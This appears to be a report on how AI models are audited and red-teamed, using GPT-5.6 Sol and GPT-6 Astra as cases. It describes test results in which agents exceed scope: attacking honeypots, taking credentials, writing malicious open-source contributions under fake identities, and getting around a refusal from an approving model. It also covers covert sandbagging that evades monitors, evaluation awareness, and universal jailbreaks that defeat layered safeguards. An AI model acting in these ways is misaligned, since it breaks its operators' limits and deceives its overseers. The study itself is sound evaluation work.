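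Real flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones. Auditors in a game know, or strongly suspect, that the model has a flaw, and they can stop once they find it, whereas a real model may have several flaws or none. A planted flaw also usually comes from training aimed at producing it, which can leave obvious traces in the data, while a real one may come from thousands of small mistakes in how a developer graded ordinary tasks. On the other hand, the team that plants a flaw may work hard to hide it, and nobody has tried to hide most real flaws.

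OpenAI has a small test that avoids some of these problems by using real cases. One of its evaluations for GPT-5.6 included six tasks in which a model had to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments from the company's past experiments, without a hint about what to look for. These flaws are more natural than planted ones, but OpenAI's researchers had already found all of them, so the test can't measure how well a model would find flaws they missed.

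UK AISI's 2025 game on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) gave the red team, which planted the sandbagging, more freedom to hide its work. The red team of three or four people produced the models and chose the evaluation tasks to defeat the blue team (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). The blue team, which was the same size, then had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

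The conditions for a clear win were strict. The blue team had to:

- put at least 90% confidence on sandbagging for every model that was doing it
- put no more than 50% on any innocent model
- support each accusation with evidence that scored at least four out of seven for clarity.

The limit on accusing innocent models matters because a team that accused every model would catch all the sandbaggers without learning how to tell them apart from innocent models. UK AISI tested ten detection methods in the game.

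The blue team couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the normal ones. The red team had trained some of its models to imitate a weaker model, which defeated methods that examined only outputs. Methods that inspected the models' internals looked more promising but weren't reliable either. Further training worked best at recovering hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But further training sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

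The two games had very different results, but the second was harder in several ways. The blue team had to correctly classify several models that a hostile team had designed to fool it. Developers should probably expect something closer to the first game if they worry about careless training, but they should give more weight to the second if they worry that a capable model might hide its abilities.

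### Automated auditing

Human auditors can hold only so many conversations, so developers also use models to hold them. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short seed instruction, for example to see whether the target model would hide a mistake from its employer. An auditor model turns the instruction into a situation by writing the target's instructions, playing the user, and inventing tools and the results they return. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts for deception and other worrying behaviour, so that people can read the worst ones first.

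In the first published trial of Petri, Anthropic used 111 seed instructions to test 14 frontier models. Some models tried to report corporate wrongdoing even when the scenario made clear that the company had done nothing harmful, such as releasing clean water into the sea. These models apparently reacted more to the form of the story than to its content. A fixed test of whistleblowing would probably have included only cases of real wrongdoing, where reporting might look reasonable.

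Anthropic's system cards, such as the one for Claude Opus 5, now include an automated behavioural audit. UK AISI uses its own internal version of Petri. Automated auditing has become attractive for testing dangerous agent behaviour because the auditor can invent a company network or an internet connection, so the target can attack a simulated website without harming a real organisation.

The method still depends on the seed instructions, which people usually write or approve. An auditor may depart from its seed and find something new, but 111 seeds about office work are unlikely to expose a fault in medical advice. The judge may also give a good score to a transcript with an odd fault if its scoring guide covers only deception and sabotage. An auditor that works only in text couldn't have found GPT-4o's voice problem.

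The auditor, the judge and the target may also share blind spots, particularly if they come from the same company. Using models from different developers should reduce this problem, though models trained on similar data may still share some blind spots. As with automated attacks, people need to read some of the transcripts the judge passed. UK AISI has released a tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

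### Replaying past conversations

Invented situations may differ from what users do. In deployment simulation, OpenAI starts with real conversations instead. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who had allowed the company to use their data, removed the last answer from each, and had Sol write a new one. Automatic graders then labelled the new answers for content that OpenAI forbids and, in a separate analysis, for misaligned behaviour such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

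The results are forecasts of how often each problem will occur after release. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's turns would break its harassment policy. It also predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. A test of a few hundred prompts could not detect differences this small.

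To check the method, OpenAI replayed the old conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the simulated rates of forbidden content with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2, which would turn a real rate of 10 per 100,000 into a simulated rate of 12 or about 8.3. The larger errors were mainly in the rarer categories, where chance has more influence. For misaligned behaviour, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large for chance to explain easily.

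These figures measure how well the simulation reproduces a model OpenAI has already released, but not how well it predicts a new one, since users may change what they ask. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much. It compares a simulation of Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so any bias common to both should largely cancel out. But it tested many categories at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of tests, which would produce about one false alarm on average for every ten categories with no real change.

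Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions change files and other systems. OpenAI gives a separate model the original record and a copy of the code, and that model simulates the responses to the agent's commands. To test the simulations, OpenAI asks a judge to pick the real record from a pair containing one real and one simulated record. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 42% of the time for Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong 50% of the time, so the simulations are fairly convincing.

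The simulation of Sol predicted more serious misbehaviour than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used the model. The simulation of Astra, which covered 54,218 internal coding tasks, predicted an improvement, with 34 serious flags compared with 73 for Sol. The flags include actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as switching off a monitoring system. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, although its total was lower.

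#### Rare failures and new uses

Even 54,218 tasks are too few to rule out a rare disaster. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 tasks, the chance of seeing none in a sample of n tasks is about e^(−n/100,000), which is 58% for this simulation. The monitor flagged neither model in the most severe category, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The 95% upper limit on the rate of such actions is therefore about one in 18,000. At that rate, an agent could still take about 55 such actions in a million tasks. The limit also assumes that the monitor would recognise every case.

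A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem of new uses. People ask a model to do what they think it can do, so conversations with GPT-5.5 contain few tasks that only a stronger model could attempt. OpenAI's ChatGPT simulation also left out conversations with images or sound, so it would have missed a fault like GPT-4o's imitation of voices. And because the simulation replaces only the final turn, it can't show whether a new model would have steered the conversation somewhere unusual several messages earlier.

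OpenAI looked through Sol's simulated ChatGPT answers for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. An earlier model, GPT-5.1, had introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model did arithmetic in its web browser while behaving as if it had searched for information. A habit like that doesn't depend on an unusual situation, so replaying ordinary questions could reveal it.

To study rare failures, UK AISI gives a model a record in which sabotage has already begun and observes what the model does next. It calls this a continuation evaluation. Sol actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, and in 76% of those cases it reasoned about the sabotage privately without telling the user. Testers would need far more runs to collect such cases if they waited for the model to start sabotage on its own. The 1% applies only after sabotage has begun, so it isn't an estimate of how often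 Sol would sabotage anything in normal use.

### Tests built from incidents

An incident shows developers a failure they hadn't planned for, and they can then test whether the next model would repeat it. OpenAI ran such a test using a honeypot, which contains planted targets. The assigned problems were so hard that Astra solved them legitimately only 1.3% of the time, while taking the answer from a planted target required about as much effort as solving one of the easier problems. OpenAI set its safeguards to monitor but not block. Sol often attacked the targets, and Astra never did.

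The Hugging Face incident also involved agents that found and encouraged one another. In a sample of honeypot runs, Sol speculated about other agents and the possibility of contacting them in 43%, compared with under 4% for Astra. OpenAI also gave each model a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where other agents had supposedly left improper instructions. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

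UK AISI built its test after models had tried to slip malicious code into real open-source projects. The institute called the behaviour in its own July incident "possible, sustained, and new". In the simulation, an agent that has already failed at a difficult hacking exercise finds what looks like an accidental internet connection. Other models simulate the response to everything the agent does.

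Astra did worse than Sol on this test. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra wrote malicious contributions to outside software, created fake identities to deceive the software's developers, and sometimes made useful contributions first to gain their trust.

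| | OpenAI's honeypot | UK AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Working software in an isolated exercise | Other models simulate every system |
| Forbidden target | Services planted beside the exercise | Open-source projects on a simulated internet |
| Limit on the agent | Implied | Unclear about internet access, or explicit in a second version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacked in 55.4% of runs | Completed an attack in 6.3% |
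| GPT-6 Astra | No attacks | Completed an attack in 29.2% |

These results are compatible, because a model can respect one boundary and ignore another. OpenAI says it built no training environments to imitate the honeypot, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned from this not to tamper with the systems around an exercise, without also learning to leave a stranger's software project alone.

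Capability could explain part of the reversal too. Creating a believable false identity and getting code accepted takes skill and patience. The UK figures count completed attacks, so Astra could score higher than Sol even if the two were equally willing to try. But in the honeypot test, OpenAI counted substantial attacks whether or not they succeeded, so a lack of skill can't explain Astra's zero.

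The wording of the rules made a large difference. According to the Astra card, the agent went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The later account gives a much higher rate, 29.2%, perhaps because UK AISI used different scenarios or counted differently, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

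An explicit rule therefore helps a great deal, but someone has to think of it first. In a set of runs likely to produce the behaviour, Astra considered its scope every time, and it asked the user for permission in 81% of cases. In 27%, however, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and its reasoning sometimes identified these messages as automated.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, interprets the results more harshly, arguing that OpenAI's training suppresses one visible failure at a time and leaves the underlying misalignment in place. Part of its evidence is that Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in the coding simulation, but almost as many minor ones. The card contradicts the claim about minor flags, which fell from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, a drop of about 30%. Serious flags fell by 53%, so the post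 is still right that the worst behaviour improved more.

Two of OpenAI's other tests are evidence that the improvement was not purely narrow, because OpenAI built them after it had finished training Astra. In one, a second model refuses to approve an action. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the agent meets a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra's training seems to have carried over to barriers it could see. UK AISI's test had no such barrier, which may be why Astra did badly there.

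Incident-based tests come too late for the incident that inspired them, but they are still valuable because they give a developer a realistic case and a clear idea of what would count as a repeat. They can make a model look safer than it is, though, if the developer trains it until it passes and assumes that related failures have gone too. Having someone else design a second test from the same kind of incident, as UK AISI did here, is a useful precaution. If OpenAI had published only the honeypot result, readers would have seen Astra's result of zero but no evidence of its supply-chain attacks.

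### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave well in a test because it detects that it's in one. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can affect every method in this section. Testers usually measure it by searching a model's chain of thought for statements that the situation looks like a test.

Apollo Research found such statements in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, compared with 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that Sol might have been less aware of the tests or might only have been less open about its awareness. Sol also often guessed wrong. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, it was completely mistaken about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

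The rate rose again with Astra. In Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At its highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 43% in a different round of testing, and at least one of its two rates came from an early version of the model, so a single percentage can't describe how aware a model is in general.

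A simple calculation shows when awareness matters most. Suppose that a model recognises a share a of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at a rate r when it thinks the situation is real. Then

observed failure rate = (1 − a) × r.

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra recognised half of its runs as tests and falsified no labels in those, its rate in the rest would be about 0.34%, still far below Sol's. If it recognised 99% of them, the rate in the rest would be 17%. The share of samples in which Astra mentions a test is only a rough minimum for the share it recognises as tests, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo had three days for its work, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

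Awareness can also distort results in the other direction, because a model that thinks nothing is real may attack a target it would otherwise leave alone. Astra often considered the possibility that UK AISI's environment was simulated, and it sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that no one could be hurt, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence of danger. But a model that attacks only what it believes is simulated is still dangerous, because in earlier incidents models from other developers mistook real targets for simulated ones. UK AISI was running further experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card.

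Making tests more realistic is the obvious remedy, and replayed conversations do fairly well. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, much less than in Apollo's tests, and Sol's did in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on tasks where Astra mentioned a test, although OpenAI couldn't exclude any tasks where it recognised a test without mentioning it.

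Realistic tests are difficult to build for agents because agents can inspect their environment. UK AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still named the institute, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity. A capable agent in a safety test could use the same clues to recognise that it is being tested.

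Testers can also change the model's internal activity. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test, then repeated some of their alignment tests. The model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that recognising the tests had been improving its results. This method doesn't depend on what the model writes, but testers need access to its activations and need to have found the right patterns.

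### When the model hides its ability

Sandbagging presents a similar problem for capability tests, because a model that deliberately gives wrong answers about biology may get weaker safeguards than it needs. Sol's accuracy did not fall when Apollo gave it a reason to answer incorrectly. This is reassuring about Sol's behaviour in that test, but it doesn't show whether a later model could sandbag unnoticed.

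OpenAI examined that question for Astra by telling the model to underperform. On a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both Astra and Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% on request. OpenAI then used a monitor to look for signs of deliberate failure in the chain of thought alone. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. It caught none of Astra's on an internal set of programming tasks.

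The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring read the whole record but still caught almost no sandbagging by either model on the multiple-choice questions. On the programming tasks, it caught 2.1% of Astra's sandbagging when the model was trying to hide it. A wrong answer looks much the same whether a model gave it on purpose or by mistake. An attack on a planted target is easier to spot, and in a related test, a monitor that could see Astra's actions caught every successful one.

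Astra underperformed because OpenAI told it to, so these results are evidence of ability, not inclination. When the instructions mentioned the monitor but didn't ask Astra to evade it, Astra didn't try to hide its sandbagging. But in the honeypot test, a similar mention led Astra to write down less of its reasoning, and the monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer of its attacks. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

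Astra also has less need to write its reasoning down. UK AISI estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the increase may come from problems that Astra had already seen in training. When a model can do more reasoning without writing it down, testers have less to read, which weakens measurements of both sandbagging and evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says that the company needs ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

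One candidate is the further training that restored hidden performance in UK AISI's sandbagging game. It can't reliably identify which models were sandbagging, but a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is can train every model on correct examples of the task and use the higher score. Outside testers would need permission to fine-tune the model, which is deeper access than any developer reported giving them in the Future of Life Institute's two surveys.

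## Deciding when testing is enough

None of these methods can prove that a model has no failures left to find, so at some point the developer has to stop testing and decide whether to release it. OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 is an unusually well-documented example, because the company published its threat models, the results of its own attacks and a finding from UK AISI. OpenAI released the model even though the institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing and expected that more work would find others.

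OpenAI's decision to release may have been reasonable. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a developer that waited for the institute to find none might never release anything. But OpenAI had to justify the release on grounds other than an absence of jailbreaks.

### The attackers OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a model needs (OpenAI, 2026). A model that reaches the framework's "High" level in a field needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It judged that none reached "Critical", the highest level, in cybersecurity.

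OpenAI was mainly concerned about novices who might use the model to make and deploy a known biological or chemical threat. It also considered experts who might use it to modify a known biological threat. Its most detailed test scenario followed the steps someone might take to turn a known respiratory virus into a weapon, which the company had mapped with outside specialists. OpenAI expects such a person to need repeated help tailored to each problem that comes up. It is therefore less concerned about a single dangerous answer getting past one layer of safeguards than about steady access to such answers, and it relies on frequent refusals and bans to interrupt that access.

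OpenAI had also begun to prepare for later models that might help an expert develop a new kind of threat. It wrote four scenarios and developed six proxy tasks from them. It showed the scenarios to selected outsiders but did not publish them. When red teamers attempted these tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts.

The cyber threat model has three catastrophic outcomes:

- an intrusion into industrial control systems
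- an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software
- a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banks.

Attackers who might try these include mid-tier nation states, terrorist groups and criminal organisations. OpenAI thinks a shortage of skill, staff, hardware and money currently holds them back. It also wanted to stop less capable people from attacking many poorly protected targets at once.

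### Why universal jailbreaks were the target

A serious model-assisted cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI argues that if the attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each turn, the model performs worse and the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially. It therefore worried much less about a jailbreak that works on one task than about one that works on nearly everything.

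Whether an attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of steps depends on how much work is lost when a jailbreak fails. In a hypothetical attack with 20 steps, each step needs a new jailbreak that works half the time. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, only about one run in a million succeeds. If the attacker can keep earlier progress and retry the failed step, the whole attack takes about 40 attempts. Account bans make failure a bigger setback, but an attacker who has saved the model's work can sometimes continue from another account. A universal jailbreak removes the difficulty in either case because it works at every step.

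OpenAI had widened this threat model by the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September. It still gave priority to broadly reusable attacks, but it also tracked task-specific jailbreaks that enable an important step towards severe harm. The wider threat model also covered users who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces across several sessions or accounts. Widening it seems right, since an attacker stuck at only one step doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

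### The layers an attacker had to get past

GPT-5.6 is trained to refuse harmful requests, which is one layer of protection. In Sol and Terra, classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for material related to biology or cybersecurity and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which identifies the kind of threat, if any, that the answer poses and blocks answers in high-risk categories.

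OpenAI tested this monitoring system on deliberately difficult examples, some from real traffic and some synthetic. The table shows its recall, the share of high-risk examples it flagged.

| What the system flagged | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The system missed 19.4% of the cyber examples. Because the examples were hard, it probably misses a smaller share of ordinary misuse, but it would presumably miss a larger share of attempts by an attacker with a jailbreak.

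The figures also allow a rough test of whether the two checks fail independently. The overall rates are higher than the rates for prompts and answers, so "overall" presumably counts an example that the system caught at either point. If misses on prompts and answers were unrelated, the system would miss about 5% of the cyber examples (25.1% × 20.2%). It actually missed almost four times as many. Checking the prompt as well as the answer raised the overall rate by less than one percentage point, so the two checks mostly missed the same examples. The biology system also missed about four times as many examples as it would if the checks failed independently, 5.2% instead of 1.3%.

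The checks on prompts and answers share weaknesses, probably because both use the same monitoring system. The model's refusals of biological requests may be more independent, because OpenAI trains them separately from its classifiers so that the two won't fail together. But OpenAI doesn't publish the share of attacks that get past both, which is needed to judge how well the layered defence works.

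On biology, GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals alone gave slightly less protection than GPT-5.5's. It responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe test prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5, but it needlessly refused only about 1% of harmless ones, down from 8%.

An outside test by SecureBio was less favourable. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a refusal rate of 66% on high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly. SecureBio chose the prompts that it thought a model should refuse, but OpenAI's policy may allow some of them, so part of the gap between 66% and OpenAI's own figures could be a disagreement about what a model should refuse. The answers Sol gave to high-risk prompts also varied in how risky they were. Even so, a planner who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have overestimated the biology safeguards.

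### A large search and a small team

Three groups of testers looked for universal jailbreaks before the public release.

| Testers | Effort | Inside information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attackers | Over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours | Not described for this search | Best attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, then 0% after fixes |
| Four private red-teaming firms | More than a month, from 3 June | Monitor's chain of thought; classifier labels in real time | Weaknesses that OpenAI mitigated before launch |
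| UK AISI | Several rounds | The same, plus the exact wording of the policies | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

OpenAI combined several automated methods, including reinforcement learning, to search for jailbreaks. It then tried its best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to see whether the same attack worked across many tasks and whether it made the model less capable. A jailbreak that leaves the model unable to finish the work is of little use to an attacker.

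This jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. Without blocking, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks normally and 83.0% with the jailbreak. With all the safeguards on, it solved 10.0% with the jailbreak during OpenAI's first campaign, so the safeguards prevented most of what it could otherwise have done. OpenAI used the result to decide what to strengthen, and the model then solved none of the tasks with the same jailbreak.

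The 0% is good evidence that OpenAI fixed this attack but weak evidence about other attacks, because OpenAI already knew about this one when it designed the fixes. The size of the search adds little to that evidence. Seven hundred thousand hours of computing takes about 80 years on one chip but about three days on 10,000 chips, and even a very large search can be limited to variations on the same few ideas.

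The four firms had all worked with OpenAI on earlier launches and used both human and automated attacks. They tested through a special interface that behaved like the product, and they counted a jailbreak as universal if it produced forbidden output on several examples, as judged by a scoring guide for each field. OpenAI then tried the candidate jailbreaks on longer cyber tasks to find the ones that would help an agent through a whole attack, which it considered the most important to block.

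The firms had about five weeks before the public release, but OpenAI began a limited preview for trusted partners in late June, about three weeks into the firms' work. The remaining work could improve the safeguards for the public, but it couldn't inform the decision to start the preview.

UK AISI's jailbreaks worked on long agentic tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public hacking benchmarks. A small team of experts thus took hours to jailbreak a model that OpenAI had tried to harden with a very large search. The institute's inside information must explain part of this, and some rounds may have taken place before OpenAI made its strongest fixes. OpenAI doesn't report how many CyberGym tasks the model solved under UK AISI's jailbreaks with the safeguards on, so we can't compare the jailbreaks directly with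 the automated attack's 10.0%.

### Why OpenAI could still call the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI's staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which included details that might help an attacker. The company's Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on the report, and OpenAI then decided the safeguards were sufficient for general release. The public summary in the system card gives no number of jailbreaks, or of hours needed to find one, that would have stopped the launch, so outsiders have to judge the decision by the arguments for it.

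#### Layered defence

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* starts from the premise that no single safeguard can stop a determined attacker. Each layer catches some of what the others miss, and an attacker has to succeed at many steps before causing severe harm. This reasoning holds up well for attackers who improvise, since every extra request gives the safeguards another chance to stop them. If the safeguards had an independent 5% chance of stopping each request, an attacker would get through 100 requests in a row only about 0.6% of the time.

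UK AISI's result undermines the argument in the most important case, a universal jailbreak. If such a jailbreak works on one request, it will probably work on the next 99, so the successes aren't independent. The institute used this kind of attack to complete long tasks. Layers that block many separate attempts may therefore do much less against one reusable attack, and adding another layer helps only if it blocks that attack.

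#### The cost to the attacker

OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model and tries to make finding one take considerable time and effort. UK AISI often found one in only hours. Unlike UK AISI's testers, a real attacker can't see the monitor's reasoning or the classifier's labels and may know much less about jailbreaks, so finding the same jailbreak might take weeks. But nobody has published a way to estimate how long an ordinary attacker would need from how long a well-informed expert took.

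The effort of finding a universal jailbreak is also a bigger obstacle for some attackers than for others. A novice who wants a biological weapon may be unable to find such a jailbreak. Nation states and large criminal groups, the attackers in OpenAI's most serious cyber scenarios, can hire people who can. A few weeks of skilled work would be a small part of the effort needed to attack a country's industrial systems. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, everyone else can use it without that work until OpenAI fixes it.

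#### Account enforcement

OpenAI can send an account that accumulates enough warnings to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do or ban it. In cybersecurity, repeated attempts to chain exploits can trigger this. Someone who is still developing a jailbreak will probably fail many times and attract attention, whereas UK AISI's testers had no limit on failed attempts.

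That does distinguish the test from an attack, but the protection is weaker once the jailbreak works, because enforcement starts from the same monitoring systems that the jailbreak has to get past. If the monitors label a harmful conversation harmless, the account gets no warning for it. An attacker could also develop the jailbreak with disposable accounts and then use it from one with no warnings. When a business offers GPT-5.6 to its own customers, OpenAI can single out one end user only if the business supplies an identifier, which is optional.

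OpenAI doesn't report whether its enforcement system would have caught UK AISI's testers, or how soon. OpenAI could find out by running the system on the records of their tests without acting on the warnings. If the system would have banned the testers on the first afternoon, UK AISI's result would be much less worrying.

#### Continued testing and rapid repair

OpenAI kept its automated red teaming running after release and set up a team to reproduce, fix and retest new jailbreaks. In its launch statement, quoted by IT Brief UK, OpenAI conceded that "there is no such thing as perfect security" and that people would find new jailbreaks. On this view, pre-release testing doesn't have to find every jailbreak, as long as OpenAI can fix new ones before anyone uses them to do serious harm.

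How well this works depends on how quickly attackers find jailbreaks compared with how quickly OpenAI notices and fixes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI takes two days to notice and fix each jailbreak, and attackers then need ten days to find another. A working jailbreak would exist for two days in every twelve, or about 17% of the time. If attackers needed only ten hours, as a team like UK AISI's might, one would exist about 83% of the time.

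By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expected to find similar ones. This suggests that the fixes blocked particular attacks but left at least some of the underlying weakness in place. There was also reason for UK AISI to check the fixes itself, because a configuration problem had prevented it from verifying OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.6 card doesn't report that UK AISI confirmed the new fixes.

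Repair can't undo harm either. If a jailbreak helps someone plan a break-in, fixing it the next day will stop other people from using it, but the first person will still have the plan. Rapid repair is therefore most useful against attackers who need the model's help repeatedly, as OpenAI expects biological attackers will.

#### What the model could do without safeguards

The argument least weakened by UK AISI's result is about the model's abilities more than its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working exploit on its own. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic attack by itself, jailbreaking it is less useful to an attacker. OpenAI also judged that wide access would help defenders more than attackers, because the model was better at finding and fixing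 flaws than at exploiting them.

A skilled attacker could still do the steps that the model can't. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as a reason for strengthening the safeguards. The argument also stops applying as models improve. In September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which meant that safety depended more on the safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen those safeguards.

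The US government also influenced the timing. OpenAI had limited the June preview to trusted partners at the government's request, and Khaleej Times' *OpenAI to launch powerful new GPT-5.6 model publicly on July 9* (2026) describes reports that the government then approved a wider launch. So OpenAI's tests alone wouldn't fully explain the release date.

Together, these arguments make a reasonable case that GPT-5.6's safeguards would frustrate most novices and opportunists, but a much weaker case that they would frustrate the well-resourced cyber attackers in OpenAI's threat model. Against those attackers, OpenAI relied heavily on the limits of the model's abilities and on enforcement and repair, and it did not publish how quickly either happens.

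### What finding nothing would have meant

If UK AISI had found no jailbreaks, the result would have been more reassuring, but how much more would depend on what the testers tried. The calculations below use invented numbers.

If every trial has the same chance p of revealing a failure, and trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

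p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a test produces no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%. The same formula gives the upper limit of one in 18,000 for Astra's most severe misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks.

Even a 1% success rate matters because an attacker can try many times. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds if the true rate is at the upper bound.

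| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

Even after 300 clean trials, an attacker who tries 1,000 times could therefore be almost certain to succeed. The true success rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that. If the judge misses one success in five, the bound after 300 apparently clean trials rises to about 1.25%.

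#### Several teams that find nothing

Developers often hire several teams so that one can find what another misses. If four independent teams each have a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7^4, or 24%. With ten such teams, it falls to 3%.

Teams that think alike find fewer flaws between them. If half of all flaws are of a familiar kind that each team has a 60% chance of finding, and the other half are of a kind none of them knows to look for, each team still finds 30% of flaws on average. But the four together now miss 51% of flaws, and ten would still miss just over half, because the extra teams don't find the unfamiliar kind either. A developer in this position would gain more from one team with a different background than from six more of the same kind.

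The right conclusion from a clean result also depends on what we believed beforehand. If we were 90% sure that a universal jailbreak existed, and four independent teams, each with a 30% chance of finding one if it did, found none, we should still be about 68% sure. With the teams that think alike, we should be about 82% sure. OpenAI considers it likely that every model has some universal jailbreaks, so a clean result should usually persuade us that they are harder to find, not that none exist.

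#### Why attackers break the calculation

The 3/n rule works when future conversations will resemble the sampled ones, as in ordinary use. But attackers don't choose their requests at random. If 99% of possible attacks fail, an attacker will search for one that works and keep using it, so the attacker's success rate will have little to do with the rate measured in the test.

Attackers also learn from each failure, so attempts aren't independent and the chance of success changes. A person who changes approach on each of 20 attempts may explore more than a program that repeats one idea a thousand times. Planners therefore can't use the formula with a number of adversarial attempts to calculate a limit on what attackers can achieve. The result applies only to how often that set of attacks, made in that way, would succeed.

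In the Astra campaign, OpenAI again hired four private firms to look for jailbreaks, and this time they found none that met its criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to get the model to do things that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving it able to do them well. Old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them also failed to produce a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks.

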